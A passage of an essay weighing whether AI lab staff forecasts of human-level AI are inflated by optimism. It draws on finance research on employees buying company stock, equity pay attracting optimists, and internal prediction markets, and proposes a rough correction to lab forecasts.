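The way employees invest their retirement savings suggests that they are optimistic rather than informed. In 2001 the economist Shlomo Benartzi studied 142 companies whose employees could put retirement savings into the company's own shares. Employees put about 40% of the contributions they controlled into those shares at the companies where the shares had done best over the previous ten years, and about 10% where they had done worst. But these choices did not predict how the shares would do next. *Employees' Investment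 Decisions About Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson, Madrian and colleagues, 2004), a study of 94,191 savers, also found that high past returns led people to invest more of their savings in their employer.

These savers were extrapolating from the past, which rarely works for shares because the price already reflects a company's past success. People who believe in scaling also extrapolate, but trading doesn't remove trends in AI performance as it tends to in share prices, and the trends they rely on have continued so far.

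Babenko and Sen suggest reasons for the conflicting results. Benartzi had data for only one point in time and did not adjust returns for risk. Share purchase plans also offer a large discount, and people use them differently from a pension. Someone may never have revisited the pension investments they chose years ago, in which case those choices would not reflect what they recently learned at work.

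Even the favourable studies don't show that employees are realistic. Babenko and Sen compared companies with one another. If every workforce overestimated its company's share returns by 20 percentage points, the most confident workforces would still be at the companies that did best, and their purchases would predict returns just as well. Employees can therefore know a good deal about which companies will succeed and still be too optimistic about almost all of them.

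The 91% in Anthropic's staff poll measures confidence at a single moment, and a uniform bias would distort it. A fall to 75% after a new training run, or a sharp difference between two labs that asked the same question, would be better evidence than the 91% alone, because a uniform bias would affect both figures similarly.

### Does stock pay attract optimists?

Many companies give shares or options to staff who have almost no effect on the share price. An employee who owns a hundred-thousandth of a company and adds $1 million to its value gains $10. In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) used data on options given to middle managers to test whether companies grant options to motivate people to work harder, to attract a particular kind of employee, or to keep staff from leaving. They rejected the first explanation and found the other two consistent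 with the data. In a 2001 draft, they had already found that options gave almost no incentive to employees below the top executives in any company with more than about ten workers.

Paying employees partly in equity can attract optimists, even if a lab never asks applicants about AI, because optimists think the equity is worth more. Suppose a lab offers $300,000 in cash and shares with a market value of $200,000, while a bank offers $450,000 in cash. An engineer who expects the shares to double values the lab's offer at $700,000 and takes it. An engineer who expects them to halve values the offer at $400,000 and goes to the bank. Both would have joined the lab for $500,000 in cash.

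Bergman and Jenter (2007), in *Employee sentiment and stock option compensation*, object to this argument that the optimist could work at the bank and buy the lab's shares with the salary. Employee optimism alone therefore does not make options a good way for a company to pay people. The company must also offer something that staff prefer to ordinary shares, or its shares must be overpriced. Still, they found that companies gave options to ordinary staff more widely when those staff were likely to be too optimistic about the shares.

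Until November 2026, most people could not buy Anthropic's shares. For an engineer who thought the company would become enormously valuable, the main way to get a stake was to work there, so stock pay probably attracted optimists more strongly than it does at most public companies. That effect should be weaker now that anyone can buy the shares. It should always have been weaker at Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, has long been publicly traded and earns money from many things besides AI.

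People can be optimistic about a lab's shares without having short timelines. They might expect Anthropic to make a fortune from coding tools while thinking human-level AI is decades away. And someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2030 has little reason to value shares they can't sell until 2029. Suppose optimism about the shares has a correlation of 0.5 with short timelines and 0.4 with joining, and nothing else connects timelines with joining. Then the correlation between short timelines and joining, ρ in the earlier model, would be 0.2, which lowers the typical forecast from 20 years among qualified people to about 14 among staff. Stock pay could plausibly produce a noticeable gap, but not one as large as that between 20 years and 5.

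### From the next quarter to the next decade

Employees in these studies were mostly forecasting the near future. Google's traders looked no more than about three months ahead. Option exercises and Glassdoor answers predicted outcomes over the next six months, and share purchases over the next year. Staff can see much of what will decide outcomes that close. At a lab, they know whether the next model is late, whether a training run has gone worse than expected and whether customers are renewing. Their forecasts of what the lab will release next spring therefore deserve a good deal of trust, except on the exact date.

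The date of human-level AI depends much more on work that nobody has started. Current projects provide some evidence, but they don't show staff which problems will remain in five years or how hard those problems will be. Staff also get much less practice. Google's traders saw results every quarter and still took two and a half years to lose their bias, whereas someone forecasting human-level AI may wait decades for a single result.

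The figures from Google allow only a rough correction to lab forecasts. On questions with two answers, traders priced the outcome that was better for the company at 46%, but it happened 20% of the time, so their odds were about 3.4 times the true odds. Dividing an employee's odds by the same factor would lower a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2030 to about 31%. But the Google questions often concerned deliberately ambitious targets, and the traders' bias later disappeared. The correction could therefore be too harsh for an experienced researcher who has thought carefully about the date, or too mild for a forecast that has never been tested against results.
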